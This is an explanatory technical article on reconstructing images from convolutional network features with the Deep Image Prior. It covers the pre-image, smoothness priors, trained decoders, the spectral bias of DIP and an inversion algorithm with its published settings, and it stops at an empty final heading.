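# Visualising What Neural Network Layers Encode with the Deep Image Prior, and the Limits of the Method

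## Reconstructing an image from a network's features

Feature inversion is a way of studying neural networks that process images. Such a network turns a picture into successive sets of numbers and computes a label, such as "fox", from the last set. Feature inversion takes the numbers from one point inside the network and searches for a picture that would produce them. Researchers compare that picture with the original to try to tell what information about the original the network has kept at that point and what it has dropped. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, were the first to do this for the large convolutional networks then coming into use.

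Many images can produce the same features, so every inversion method needs a way to choose one. The earliest methods used a hand-written smoothness rule or a second network trained on photographs. The Deep Image Prior, which relies on the structure of an untrained network, was a later attempt to improve on both.

### Images, layers and features

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers (red, green and blue) that usually run from 0 to 255. Most of the early inversion work used AlexNet, which takes images of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers each. AlexNet was trained to sort 1.2 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories.

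Each convolutional layer in the network slides small filters over its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Its output is a stack of grids, called channels, with one for each filter. Pooling steps between these layers shrink the grids by keeping only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. In the final, fully connected layers, every output depends on the whole input, and the outputs are no longer arranged in a grid. An image's features at a layer are the numbers that the layer outputs for that image.

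AlexNet has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, and three fully connected ones, fc6 to fc8. Based on the layer sizes in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015), conv1 outputs 290,400 numbers, nearly twice as many as the image contains. Conv5 outputs 43,264, fc6 and fc7 output 4,096 each, and fc8 outputs 1,000, one per category.

A layer is invariant to a change in the image if the change leaves its features unchanged. Recognition requires some invariance, since a network must recognise a fox on the left or right of the frame, in sun or shade. But training on labels only rewards correct labels. Nobody specifies which differences the network should ignore, or at which layer, and the label alone does not reveal this. The number of features doesn't show how much of the image they preserve either. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature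 Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides the image into patches. Its features form a 14 × 14 × 768 block, which contains exactly as many numbers as its 224 × 224 colour input. The block could still hold everything in the image or much less, and finding out requires trying to reconstruct the image from it.

### The pre-image

Write x₀ for the original image and Φ(x) for the features that some layer of the studied network outputs for an image x. The weights of the studied network stay fixed throughout. The pre-image is the set of all images with the same features as the original, which Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2020), in *Deep Image Prior*, write as

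Φ⁻¹(Φ(x₀)) = {x : Φ(x) = Φ(x₀)}.

The layer has kept whatever all the images in this set have in common and has lost information where they differ. For a deep layer, the set is very large. The 1,000 outputs of fc8 can constrain at most 1,000 independent directions of change in the 154,587 pixel values, so any image can be altered slightly in at least 153,587 independent ways that, to a first approximation, leave every output the same.

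Nobody can list such a set, so in practice one searches for members of it. The search minimises the feature loss,

E(x) = ||Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)||²,

the squared distance between the features of a candidate image and the target features. The usual procedure starts from an image of random noise and computes its features. It then works out, by running the network's calculations backwards, how each pixel value should change to reduce E, changes all the pixels a little in that direction, and repeats this some hundreds of times. The original image enters only through its features. Recent definitions keep the plurality in view: *Readout Representation* (2025) defines feature inversion as finding the set of inputs that minimise the loss, although any single run returns just one of them.

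### An encoder that keeps only brightness

The trouble this causes is easiest to see without a network. Let Φ output one number per pixel, the brightness

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B.

The weights come from the International Telecommunication Union's standard *Studio encoding parameters of digital television* (2011). A red pixel (200, 0, 0) has a brightness of 59.8, a green pixel (0, 102, 0) has 59.9, and a grey pixel (60, 60, 60) has exactly 60, so all three round to 60. There are about 16.7 million possible colours and, after rounding, 256 brightness levels, so about 65,000 colours share each level on average.

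Suppose a colour has to be reconstructed from Y = 60 alone. The feature contains no hue, but gradient descent on E will still produce one. Each step changes R, G and B in proportion to their weights in the formula, so a pixel that starts black ends at roughly (40, 79, 15), a dull green. A pixel that starts at a dark red, (150, 0, 0), ends near (160, 20, 4), which is still red. Both match the target perfectly. A rule that favours smooth images would not favour either colour, since a plain red patch is exactly as smooth as a plain green one. A method fitted to many photographs might return green wherever the brightness pattern looks like a lawn, and it would usually be right, but it would be getting the green from those photographs rather than from the feature.

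A method's prior is whatever makes it favour some images over others that match the features equally well. In this broad sense, the prior includes the starting point as well as any explicit rule. Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, makes the same point about real networks: the starting point, the regulariser and the path of the optimisation together select one image from the set that matches the features. Someone who concluded from the dull green result above that the encoder retains colour would be wrong, and nothing in the picture would reveal the mistake. The pattern of light and dark can be trusted because it is the same in every image that matches the features.

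### Why the search needs a regulariser

In a real network, the parts of the picture that the features don't determine tend to come out as noise. One reason, as the brightness example shows, is that descent doesn't change components of the picture that have no effect on the features, so a search that starts from noise keeps some of it. Another is that photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible grids of pixel values. A network trained only on photographs can respond in any way to the rest, so, as Ulyanov and colleagues point out, a direct search may end in "artifacts", unnatural images that produce the right feature values.

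The network's layers also push the search towards noisy images. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about synthesising images that excite chosen neurons, attributes much of the noise to pooling and to convolutions that skip positions. When the calculation runs backwards, these steps create a checkerboard pattern in the pixel changes, which builds up over many iterations. According to the article, this is only part of the explanation.

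People generally cannot recognise what such images depict. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues synthesised images to match a photograph's features at successive layers of a network and asked people to sort them into 16 classes. According to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), the study covered more than a dozen networks. Images matched to early layers remained somewhat interpretable, but those matched to deep layers looked like noise, and people's accuracy on them fell nearly to chance. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms the result for late layers of single networks.

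These images are genuine members of the pre-image, or very close to it, and they do say something about the network. They are just not much use to someone who wants to know how it handles photographs. For that purpose the interesting set is the natural pre-image, the part of the pre-image that consists of natural-looking images. No formula picks out natural-looking images, so the usual substitute is a second term in the objective:

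minimise E(x) + λR(x),

where the regulariser R(x) is large for images that look unnatural by some simple measure, and λ sets how much that counts against a good match.

### Optimisation with a smoothness rule

For R(x) Mahendran and Vedaldi used mainly the total variation (TV) prior, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

R(x) = Σ [(x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))²]^(β/2),

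summed over all positions and colour channels. A further penalty keeps pixel values within a normal range. The exponent β matters more than one might think. Take a rise in brightness from 0 to 100 along a row of pixels. With β = 1 a single jump costs 100 and ten steps of 10 also cost 100, so the rule is indifferent between a sharp edge and a gradual one. In practice this setting produced isolated spikes in the pictures. With β = 2 the jump costs 10,000 and the ten steps cost 1,000. The spikes go away, and the edges blur. Mahendran and Vedaldi settled on β = 2 and accepted the blur.

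They inverted every layer of AlexNet for 100 photographs. For each main layer, the table gives the strength of the TV prior they chose and the remaining feature mismatch, as a percentage of the average distance between the features of two different photographs.

| Layer | Weight of the TV prior | Feature mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.5 | 10.0% |
| conv2 | 0.5 | 12.4% |
| conv3 | 5 | 14.4% |
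| conv4 | 5 | 13.3% |
| conv5 | 50 | 25.7% |
| fc6 | 50 | 18.6% |
| fc7 | 50 | 17.1% |
| fc8 | 50 | 8.5% |

The pictures from the first few layers were close to copies of the original. Those from all the convolutional layers were recognisable, but they became fuzzier with depth. From fc6 onwards, the pictures were made up of parts similar but not identical to those in the original, and some of these parts were still identifiable at fc8. The features match best at fc8, where the picture resembles the original least. A low feature loss means that the search has found an image in or near the pre-image, but it does not measure how close that image is to the original.

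The middle column is somewhat suspect too, because some of the detail missing from its deepest pictures must be due to smoothing. Mahendran and Vedaldi smoothed the deepest layers a hundred times more strongly than the first ones because the pictures were easier to interpret that way, yet they took the lack of detail as a sign that the network captures "just a sketch of the objects". When they reduced the smoothing considerably, the features still matched very accurately, but the pictures barely resembled natural images.

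Their most informative experiment was to run the search several times, starting from different noise each time. One 1,000-number code from AlexNet yielded five visibly different pictures. In a longer study, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) showed four reconstructions from the last layer of VGG-M, a similar network, and looked more closely at VGG-VD-16, a deeper one. Reconstructions of a spoonbill from a late convolutional layer of VGG-VD-16 differed slightly in the pose of the legs. Those from fc7 contained several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and scales. Reconstructions of a piece of abstract art all kept its texture but differed in the number and orientation of the edges and the colours of the patches. These differences are direct evidence of invariance, which a single picture can't provide.

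Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether the differences only reflect searches that got stuck in different places by running the search from 24 starting points for each of 24 photographs. Except under the strongest smoothing, the feature mismatch hardly varied between runs (its standard deviation was about 0.02 or less), so the pictures were about equally good solutions. But they used the strongest smoothing for the deepest layers, so this check doesn't support the same conclusion there. For those layers they used a coarser test, whether the network gives the reconstruction the same label as the original. With suitable smoothing, it did so for more than 80% of reconstructions in most cases.

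To test the regulariser, the same study showed 13 people pairs of reconstructions made with no, weak or strong smoothing and asked them to pick the one whose content was easier to understand. They preferred some smoothing to none at every layer tested, and clearly preferred strong smoothing for very deep layers. This supports using the TV prior to make reconstructions more legible, but the test did not measure whether more legible reconstructions are also more faithful.

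### A decoder trained on photographs

Dosovitskiy and Brox instead trained decoder networks to turn features back into images. They fitted a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet, using the ImageNet training photographs, to minimise the average squared pixel difference between its output and the true image. AlexNet is needed only to supply the features. After training, an inversion takes a single pass through the decoder, which lasts about 5 milliseconds, compared with the 6 seconds reported for the optimisation method.

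A decoder trained in this way has a precise target. The output that minimises the average squared error is the conditional mean,

f(φ₀) = E[x | φ = φ₀],

where this E stands for the expected value: the average of all natural images with features φ₀, weighted by how common they are. If an edge could lie at any of ten positions, the average shows a ramp ten pixels wide. Blur therefore marks what the features leave undecided, and whatever comes out sharp is something that they determine, at least among images like those in the training set.

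In the brightness example, if pixels with Y = 60 were red (200, 0, 0) half the time and green (0, 102, 0) the other half, the best decoder would return (100, 51, 0), a brown that never occurs in the data. If 90% were green, it would return (20, 92, 0), which could be mistaken for a certain answer. The brown still has a brightness of 60 because Y is a weighted sum. With a real network, the average of several images that match the features usually does not match them itself, so the decoder's image may not belong to the pre-image. Mahendran and Vedaldi objected that such an average may be less useful than separate samples for seeing what a representation leaves ambiguous.

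Pictures decoded from the convolutional layers looked much like the input but lost fine detail with depth. The error in the image roughly doubled between conv5 and fc6. Surprisingly, pictures decoded from the fully connected layers, even fc8, still showed colour and the rough position of objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures from the same layers were sharper but did not preserve colour or position.

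The decoder could in principle have supplied the colour by itself. Dosovitskiy and Brox had seen this happen when they inverted older, hand-designed image features. They computed those features from greyscale versions of the photographs, but the decoders still produced colour pictures, adding information the features lacked, as in the brightness example. Sky, sea, grass and trees often came out the right colour, though some regions stayed grey and occasionally a colour was wrong.

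For AlexNet, a test with an apple is evidence against this explanation. Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make a green one and a blue one. AlexNet's top label was pomegranate for the red apple, Granny Smith for the green and croquet ball for the blue, and the decoder recovered the colour each time from the fc8 features. Blue apples are rare enough in photographs that the blue almost certainly came from the features. Setting the five largest outputs to zero hardly worsened the reconstruction, so most of the information the decoder needed was in the low scores of the hundreds of other categories.

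The two methods give conflicting results about colour in the last layers. The decoder's positive result is the stronger evidence, because if an unusual object's colour can be recovered from the features, they must contain some trace of it. The optimisation method most likely fails because that trace is faint. A decoder can learn that a slight pattern across hundreds of scores goes with blue, while a search that stops at a mismatch of 8.5% can miss the pattern and still count as a success.

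Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained AlexNet's weights together with the decoder's, solely to reconstruct the input. The retrained pair recovered the input almost perfectly from conv5. That layer was evidently large enough to hold the detail missing from the ordinary reconstructions, and the detail had been lost because AlexNet was trained to classify. Later work, including *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, still uses trained decoders to measure what features preserve.

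### A weak prior or a learned one

The TV prior contains almost no information about the world beyond the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. It is therefore unlikely to make a lawn green without evidence from the features, but it is also too weak to suppress noise when the features leave much of the image undetermined. Ulyanov and colleagues show that its images from fc6 and fc7 are still noisy. A trained decoder gives cleaner results, but some of what it adds comes from its training set. When Dosovitskiy and Brox fed their decoders random numbers in place of real fully connected features, the decoders still produced somewhat realistic images. *Feature Visualization* describes a spectrum on which stronger regularisation gives more realistic images but a greater risk of misleading correlations. With a learned prior, it may be unclear which parts of an image came from the studied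 network and which came from the prior.

Ulyanov and colleagues proposed the Deep Image Prior to avoid this trade-off. Like total variation, this prior is not fitted to a collection of photographs, but it is still strong enough to produce legible pictures from the deep layers.

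## How an untrained network acts as an image prior

Gradient descent on an image normally treats each pixel value as a separate variable. With the Deep Image Prior (DIP), the loss stays the same, but the optimiser instead adjusts the weights of a second, untrained convolutional network, the generator, whose output is the image.

### The image as the output of a network

The formula is

x = fθ(z),

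where z is a block of random numbers, θ stands for the generator's weights and f for its architecture. Ulyanov and colleagues gave z 32 channels, each as tall and wide as the image, and normally kept it fixed. Their default generator has about two million weights, which start at random values, and an hourglass shape. The first half shrinks the grid in several steps. The second half enlarges it again by upsampling, which fills in new positions from the values around them. Skip connections carry some channels straight from the first half to the second.

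Each iteration runs the generator to get an image, computes the loss for that image and changes all the weights slightly to reduce it. The end result is

θ* = argmin E(fθ(z); x₀),  x* = fθ*(z),

where the minimum is over θ. For denoising, E is the distance between the output and the noisy photograph. For feature inversion, it is the feature loss. There is no regulariser R(x) and no dataset: every new image starts from fresh random weights. The prior is still a human choice, since someone has to pick the architecture, and Ulyanov and colleagues class it with total variation as "handcrafted".

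With the right weights, the generator can produce almost any colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, even pure noise. Such an image consists of 786,432 numbers, and the generator has more than twice as many weights. The conference version of *Deep Image Prior* defines the prior as a rule with no penalty for images the generator can produce and an infinite penalty for all others, which, taken literally, excludes almost nothing. In the journal version, Ulyanov and colleagues add the condition that the weights must not be too far from their random starting values. This condition matters because it makes the prior depend on how quickly the optimiser reaches an image rather than on whether the generator can produce it.

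A generator with two weights shows how this can happen. Let the image have two neighbouring pixels,

x₁ = a + 0.1b,  x₂ = a − 0.1b.

The right a and b can produce any pair of pixel values, but a moves both pixels together at full strength, while b moves them apart at a tenth of that strength. Suppose gradient descent minimises half the squared distance to a target, with a step size of 0.25. Each step then halves the error in the pixels' average but removes only 0.5% of the error in their difference. After ten steps, 0.1% of the error in the average remains, compared with 95% of the error in the difference. After 1,000 steps, less than 1% of either remains. Stopping at ten steps therefore gives a smooth image, although continuing would eventually reproduce the target almost exactly. Adjusting the two pixels directly would have reduced both errors at the same rate.

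For a real generator, let J be the matrix of how strongly each pixel responds to each weight. A gradient step on the pixels themselves would change them by −η∇E, where η is the step size, but a step on the weights changes them, to a first approximation, by −ηJJᵀ∇E. The matrix JJᵀ, known as the neural tangent kernel, speeds up some patterns of change and slows down others. In a convolutional generator it couples pixels strongly, because each filter acts at every position and upsampling spreads each coarse value over many pixels.

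### Noise impedance

Ulyanov and colleagues measured this effect by fitting the generator to four targets: a natural image, the same image with added noise, the same image with its pixels randomly shuffled, and white noise (independent random values at every pixel). The loss was the squared distance to the target, and it fell much faster for the natural image and its noisy copy than for the shuffled pixels and the white noise. The shuffled image contains the same pixel values as the original, so only their arrangement can explain the difference between those two.

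*Deep Image Prior* describes the generator as having "high impedance to noise and low impedance to signal". Impedance, a term from electronics for opposition to a current, here refers to the number of iterations the generator needs to fit a target. Noise takes more iterations than signal, but with enough of them the generator reproduces noise as well.

### What the generator outputs before any fitting

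With random weights and random input, the generator already produces images that look nothing like independent noise. Ulyanov and colleagues loosely call these images "samples" from the prior, although the method doesn't define a probability distribution over images. They show two for each of five architectures. Each has a distinctive palette and repeats similar structures across the frame. The size of the structures depends on the number of downsampling and upsampling steps, and skip connections give a mixture of sizes, as in photographs. The optimisation starts from such an image, so a reconstruction begins with colours and patterns unrelated to the target.

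Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior* that the distribution of such samples approaches a stationary Gaussian process as the number of channels per layer goes to infinity. In such a process, the pixel values jointly follow a normal distribution, and the correlation between two pixels depends only on the offset between them. The architecture determines how that correlation falls off with distance. In tests on one-dimensional signals, adding layers gave longer-range correlations, and so did upsampling, even when the input was white noise.

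Their formula for ReLU, a common operation that sets negative values to zero, may also explain where the palettes come from. If the inputs at two positions are uncorrelated, the outputs have a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, after one layer and about 0.49 after two. Distant pixels therefore share a random component, which would shift each colour channel in one direction across the whole picture.

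The theorem is limited as an account of DIP because it requires stationarity, which ordinary upsampling does not in general preserve, and because it describes the generator only before optimisation. Even so, Cheng and colleagues found that inference with the limiting process closely matches DIP for small networks with enough channels.

### Different architectures, different priors

Every architecture has its own Deep Image Prior. Ulyanov and colleagues tested three architectures on a benchmark of images with real-world noise and scored them by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the average squared pixel error in decibels. A higher PSNR means less error, and a gain of 10 dB means a tenth of the squared error.

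| Method | PSNR |
|---|---|
| DIP with the hourglass | 41.95 dB |
| DIP with a U-Net (wide skip connections) | 35.05 dB |
| DIP with a ResNet (no such connections) | 31.95 dB |
| CBM3D, a standard denoiser that needs no training | 30.13 dB |

The ResNet's squared error is ten times the hourglass's, although both are untrained convolutional networks. Ulyanov and colleagues speculate that wide skip connections make the U-Net fit too fast and its prior too weak, and that the ResNet fits too slowly and its prior is too strong. DIP doesn't keep its large lead over CBM3D when the noise is artificial and Gaussian. On a standard set of nine colour images, DIP scored 29.22 dB after 1,800 steps, or 31.00 dB with averaging over late iterations and two runs, while CBM3D scored 31.42 dB.

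The best architecture also depends on the task. Deeper networks were better at filling in missing parts of an image, and skip connections made the results considerably worse.

### Early stopping

A noisy photograph is the sum of a clean image and noise, and the generator fits the clean part sooner, so partway through fitting, its output is closer to the clean image than the noisy photograph is. When Ulyanov and colleagues fitted a heavily compressed JPEG, the output after 2,400 iterations had most of the picture without the blocky compression artefacts, but by 50,000 iterations the artefacts were back. The user has to stop in between, and can't use the loss to choose when, because it keeps falling.

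No single number of iterations works for every image. In *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems*, a survey and tutorial, Alkhouri, Bell and colleagues (2025) denoised four photographs of cats with the same generator, starting weights and optimiser settings. The best stopping point differed for each photograph.

One popular rule is to stop when the output's fluctuation reaches a minimum. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior*, show that this minimum often comes too soon on detailed images. They instead compare one colour channel of the output with a different, similar channel of the noisy image. This second channel stands in for a second photograph of the same scene with independent noise, which is usually unavailable. The output's expected squared distance to such a photograph would equal the true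 error plus a constant, so both would be lowest at the same iteration. On Urban100, a set of highly structured images, the fluctuation rule stopped on average 2.75 dB below the best point of the run under Gaussian noise, compared with 0.18 dB for the colour-channel rule.

Other methods change the optimisation so that the stopping point matters less. Cheng and colleagues add random noise to every weight update and average many of the resulting images. The distance to the noisy target then levels off near the noise level instead of falling to zero. In *Deep Spectral Prior*, Cheng, Zeng and colleagues (2025) match the image's frequency components instead of its pixels and report that this removes the need to stop early.

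The stopping point matters when the target is noisy, and also when the measurements leave part of the image undetermined. Alkhouri and colleagues reconstructed a knee scan from a quarter of the usual magnetic resonance measurements. The result was best after 240 iterations, and by 5,000 the generator had added false detail of a kind the measurements could not rule out. Feature inversion also leaves much of the image undetermined, so its result can depend on the stopping point even without noise in the target.

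### Low frequencies come first

Any image is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly and form the broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves form fine texture and sharp edges. Photographs have most of their power in the low frequencies, while white noise has equal power in all of them. Given a noisy photograph, a generator that fits low frequencies first, a tendency called spectral bias, therefore recovers most of the photograph before it fits much of the noise.

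*The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* (Chakrabarty and Maji, 2019) measured how quickly networks fit a one-dimensional signal made of two sine waves, one with 5 cycles and one with 50. A ten-layer convolutional generator matched the amplitude of the 5-cycle wave after 45 iterations and that of the 50-cycle wave after 151. When fully connected layers replaced the convolutions, the errors for both waves fell at the same rate. On noisy photographs, the convolutional version reached a peak of 27.47 dB, while two fully connected versions reached 20.54 and 19.17 dB.

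Their most convincing test was one that DIP should fail if this explanation is right. They added low-frequency noise to two photographs with a lot of fine detail. After 20 iterations the generator had fitted the noise but not the detail, and after 500 it had fitted everything. It never output the clean image. So DIP delays fitting anything fine-grained, whether it is noise or real detail, and reproduces smooth noise as readily as smooth parts of the photograph.

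Shi, Mettes and colleagues (2021), in *On Measuring and Controlling the Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, turned this into a measurement that works on any image, which they call Frequency-Band Correspondence. At step t they take the Fourier transform F of the output and of the target, which gives the strength of every wave in each, and divide one by the other:

H(t) = |F(output at step t)| / |F(target)|.

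H is then averaged within five bands, from the lowest frequencies to the highest. A value near 1 means that the output has about as much power in that band as the target. In denoising, removing JPEG artefacts and filling holes, the low bands approached 1 quickly, while the high bands rose later and stayed lower. The PSNR peaked when the lowest band matched the target almost perfectly and the highest was still well short, then declined as the high bands caught up. H compares only strengths, so it doesn't measure whether the detail in a band is correct. A wave of the right strength in the wrong place would also score 1.

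Shi and colleagues also altered the bias by capping how much each convolutional layer can amplify its input. With a cap of 2, the PSNR reached its peak and stayed there. With a cap of 3, it peaked and then declined, as in ordinary DIP, and with a cap of 1, even the low frequencies were fitted poorly. Together with the low-frequency noise test, this is good evidence that the order of fitting causes the denoising.

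### Where the bias comes from

This order could come from the generator's convolutional filters, which the optimiser adjusts, or from its upsampling, which usually follows a fixed formula. Bilinear upsampling, for instance, fills each gap with a weighted average of the neighbouring values. This amounts to convolution with a fixed smoothing filter, which weakens fine patterns at every stage.

Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*, attribute the effect mainly to the fixed filters. They fitted an image and pure noise with two kinds of generator. The first, the deep decoder, has fixed spatial filters, and its adjustable filters are only one pixel wide, so the optimiser can only change how the network mixes channels at each position. It fitted the image much faster than the noise. The second kind, which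 has adjustable spatial filters, fitted the image only slightly faster, and the gap vanished as they added weights.

For a two-layer version they derived the speed of fitting for each frequency. Let x be the clean signal, ε the noise, wᵢ the wave patterns from low to high frequency, and ⟨ , ⟩ the amount of a pattern that a signal contains. After τ steps,

x − output ≈ Σ wᵢ⟨wᵢ, x⟩(1 − ησᵢ²)^τ − Σ wᵢ⟨wᵢ, ε⟩[1 − (1 − ησᵢ²)^τ].

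The first sum is the part of the image still missing, and the second (without its minus sign) is the noise fitted so far. The numbers σᵢ depend only on the fixed filter, and for the usual smoothing filters they drop quickly as the frequency rises. This extends the two-pixel example from two rates to one per frequency. If the clean signal contains only the p lowest of n frequencies, stopping at the right time leaves an error of at most a constant times p/n of the noise energy. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

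This explanation partly conflicts with that of Chakrabarty and Maji, who found the bias in convolutional layers themselves. Shi and colleagues also found it after removing all upsampling, though with a lower peak PSNR. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) largely settle the matter in *The Devil is in the Upsampling* by testing the parts separately. Their decoder without spatial convolutions still denoised as long as it had upsampling, and got much worse without it. Convolutions alone also denoised, but the effect faded and noise appeared sooner as the network grew. Fixed smoothing therefore gives a more robust bias than adjustable filters do. Chakrabarty and Maji's own results support this, since at 1,280 channels per layer their convolutional generator usually fitted the fast wave first.

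The strength of the smoothing also matters. On a finely textured image, Liu and colleagues' generator did best after 2,424 iterations with the simplest upsampling, which copies the nearest value, and after 4,957 with their most strongly smoothing filter. That filter also gave the worst results because it blurred the output too much. Skip connections appear to let detail bypass some of the smoothing, so a deep network with them behaves like a shallower one.

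Kim and Lee (2026), in *Pooling-Based Context Modeling for Convolution-Free Deep Image Prior*, give more recent evidence that the adjustable filters are unnecessary. Their Pool-DIP subtracts each neighbourhood's average from the value at its centre, and the optimiser adjusts only how channels are mixed. The table gives their results for nine standard images with added noise. The last column shows the PSNR after 3,000 iterations, or 1,000 for Pool-DIP, which converges faster.

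| Generator | Adjustable spatial filters | Weights | Best PSNR in the run | PSNR at a fixed stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIP | yes | 2.30 million | 30.21 dB | 29.59 dB |
| ConvDecoder | yes | 0.89 million | 30.03 dB | 26.80 dB |
| Deep decoder | no | 0.10 million | 28.73 dB | 27.67 dB |
| Pool-DIP | no | 0.23 million | 30.55 dB | 29.81 dB |

The results in the table only partly support the common view that a generator with fewer weights is safer because it has less room to fit noise. ConvDecoder has fewer than half of DIP's weights but loses far more after its peak. It also loses more here than the deep decoder, whereas Liu and colleagues found ConvDecoder less prone to fitting noise than the deep decoder, so the training settings evidently matter too.

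For very small generators the view does have a proof behind it, which Arridge, Denker and colleagues (2026) restate in their overview, *Deep Image Prior for Computed Tomography Reconstruction*. For a one-layer deep decoder with k channels that enlarges n₀ positions to n pixels, the share of Gaussian noise energy left unfitted is, with high probability, at least

1 − 20k² log(n₀)/n,

provided k² log(n₀)/n is at most 1/32. With 16 channels, 256 × 256 positions and 512 × 512 pixels, that comes to 78%, however long the optimisation runs. The hourglass has no such guarantee. The deep decoder pays for it with a lower peak, because a network that can't fit noise also struggles with fine texture.

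### How far the theory reaches

DIP fits smooth structure before fine-grained noise, and fixed smoothing inside the generator strengthens this tendency. Both findings can count as established. Experiments with quite different generators support them, and the 2025 and 2026 surveys both take them as their starting point. Less is certain about the multi-layer hourglass network that people use in practice.

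The most developed theory treats JJᵀ as constant during the optimisation. This is exact only for infinitely wide networks, though it can be a good approximation for small ones. Alkhouri and colleagues denoised a one-dimensional signal with a three-layer, 256-channel network, and the theory's prediction closely matched the real run. They also describe a result that DIP recovers an image exactly from noise-free measurements if, roughly, the kernel can produce the true image and rarely produces patterns the measurements would miss. A separate line of theory replaces the generator with a product of two matrices and shows that gradient descent then tends towards low-rank images (those built from few independent row patterns). That argument holds only partly once the network contains non-linear steps such as ReLU.

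Both theories assume gradient descent, but in practice almost everyone uses Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. In *The Neural Tangent Link Between CNN Denoisers and Non-Local Filters*, Tachella, Tang and Davies (2020) found that plain gradient descent applies the same smoothing filter throughout the run, as the theory predicts, and that DIP performs poorly with it. With Adam, the filter changes during the run and draws on similar parts of the target image, even distant ones. They conclude that a preference for low frequencies can't be the whole explanation.

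If they are right, DIP as people normally run it favours repetition as well as smoothness. Shi and colleagues also observe that the network fits regular fine detail, such as a repeating texture, faster than random detail of the same frequency. A preference for repetition would explain why, when Ulyanov and colleagues cut large holes in photographs, the generator filled them with textures from the rest of the picture instead of the blur that smoothing alone would have left.

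## Inverting a layer with the Deep Image Prior, step by step

Feature inversion with DIP joins two networks end to end. The generator turns noise into an image, the studied network turns that image into features, and the optimiser adjusts only the generator.

### The algorithm

1. Run the original image x₀ through the studied network as far as the chosen layer, and store its features, Φ(x₀).
2. Fill z with random numbers and give the generator random starting weights θ.
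3. Run the generator to get an image, x = fθ(z).
4. Run this image through the studied network to get its features, Φ(x).
5. Compute the feature loss, E = ||Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)||².
6. Work backwards from the loss, through the studied network to the pixels and then through the generator to its weights, to find how each weight affects the loss.
7. Change all the generator's weights slightly to reduce the loss, and go back to step 3.
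8. After a set number of iterations, output the current image.

The studied network's weights, the stored features and z stay fixed throughout. The generator's weights change at every iteration, and the image, its features and the loss change with them.

Although the studied network is frozen, step 6 needs it to translate an error in the features into a change in the pixels. Let A be the matrix of how strongly each feature responds to each pixel, and J, as before, the matrix of how strongly each pixel responds to each weight. The gradient for the weights is

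∇θE = 2JᵀAᵀ(Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)).

Read from the right, this expression takes the error in the features, converts it into a desired change for each pixel (Aᵀ), and converts those changes into a desired change for each weight (Jᵀ). The desired pixel changes include none that would leave the features unaffected. Such changes can still happen, because each of the generator's weights affects many pixels at once.

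The brightness encoder shows what this does to a picture. Descent on the pixel values themselves, starting from black, reached a brightness of 60 with a dull green, (40, 79, 15). Now let a generator with two weights produce the colour:

R = a + 0.1b,  G = a,  B = a − 0.1b,

with a and b starting at 0. The loss (Y − 60)² pulls red, green and blue upwards with strengths of 35.9, 70.4 and 13.7. But a moves all three together, so the pull on a is their sum, 120. The pull on b is a tenth of the difference between red and blue, about 2.2. One step of size 0.25 gives a = 30 and b = 0.56, which is almost exactly grey, and halves the error in brightness. The run ends very close to (60, 60, 60). The green and the grey match the feature equally well, and the encoder is the same in both cases, so the difference in colour comes entirely from the generator.

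### Published settings

Ulyanov and colleagues inverted AlexNet and VGG-19, a deeper network with 16 convolutional and three fully connected layers. They list the same settings for every layer of both networks, except for the number of iterations.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Input z | 32 channels of uniform noise between 0 and 0.1 |
| Generator | hourglass with six levels of 16, 32, 64, 128, 128 and 128 channels |
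| Filter widths, level by level | 7, 7, 5, 5, 3 and 3 |
| Skip connections | 4 channels each |
| Upsampling | copies the nearest value |
| Optimiser | Adam, learning rate 0.001 |
| Iterations | 3,100 for AlexNet, 10,000 for VGG-19 |

Unlike the TV prior, DIP has no smoothing strength that varies from layer to layer, so a change in smoothing strength can't explain why two layers' pictures differ. The optimiser still could, because the same number of iterations may bring some layers much closer to a match than others.

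In the code that Ulyanov and colleagues published, the generator works on a 256 by 256 grid, which it can halve six times, down to 4 by 4. The program then crops the output to the input size of the network being studied. A final squashing function keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, so the loss doesn't need the extra penalty on extreme values that the TV method used.

Before an image enters the studied network, the program converts it to the format the network expects. It multiplies the values by 255, puts the colour channels in blue-green-red order, and subtracts a fixed average from each channel (103.939, 116.779 and 123.680 respectively). The original and the reconstruction must go through the same conversion. If the program reordered the channels of only one of them, a red fox would be reconstructed as blue from any layer that preserves colour.

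The loss in the code is the mean of the squared differences, not their sum. For fc6, averaging divides the loss by 4,096, which makes almost no difference because Adam scales its steps by the recent size of the gradient. The code doesn't correct for how large a layer's features typically are, though, so a loss of 5 at one layer and 50 at another doesn't show which layer has the better match.

More recent work keeps the scheme but changes the optimisation. *Readout Representation* uses AdamW, a variant of Adam, for 10,000 iterations, with a learning rate that falls steadily from 0.0001 to zero.

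### Loss spikes and running time

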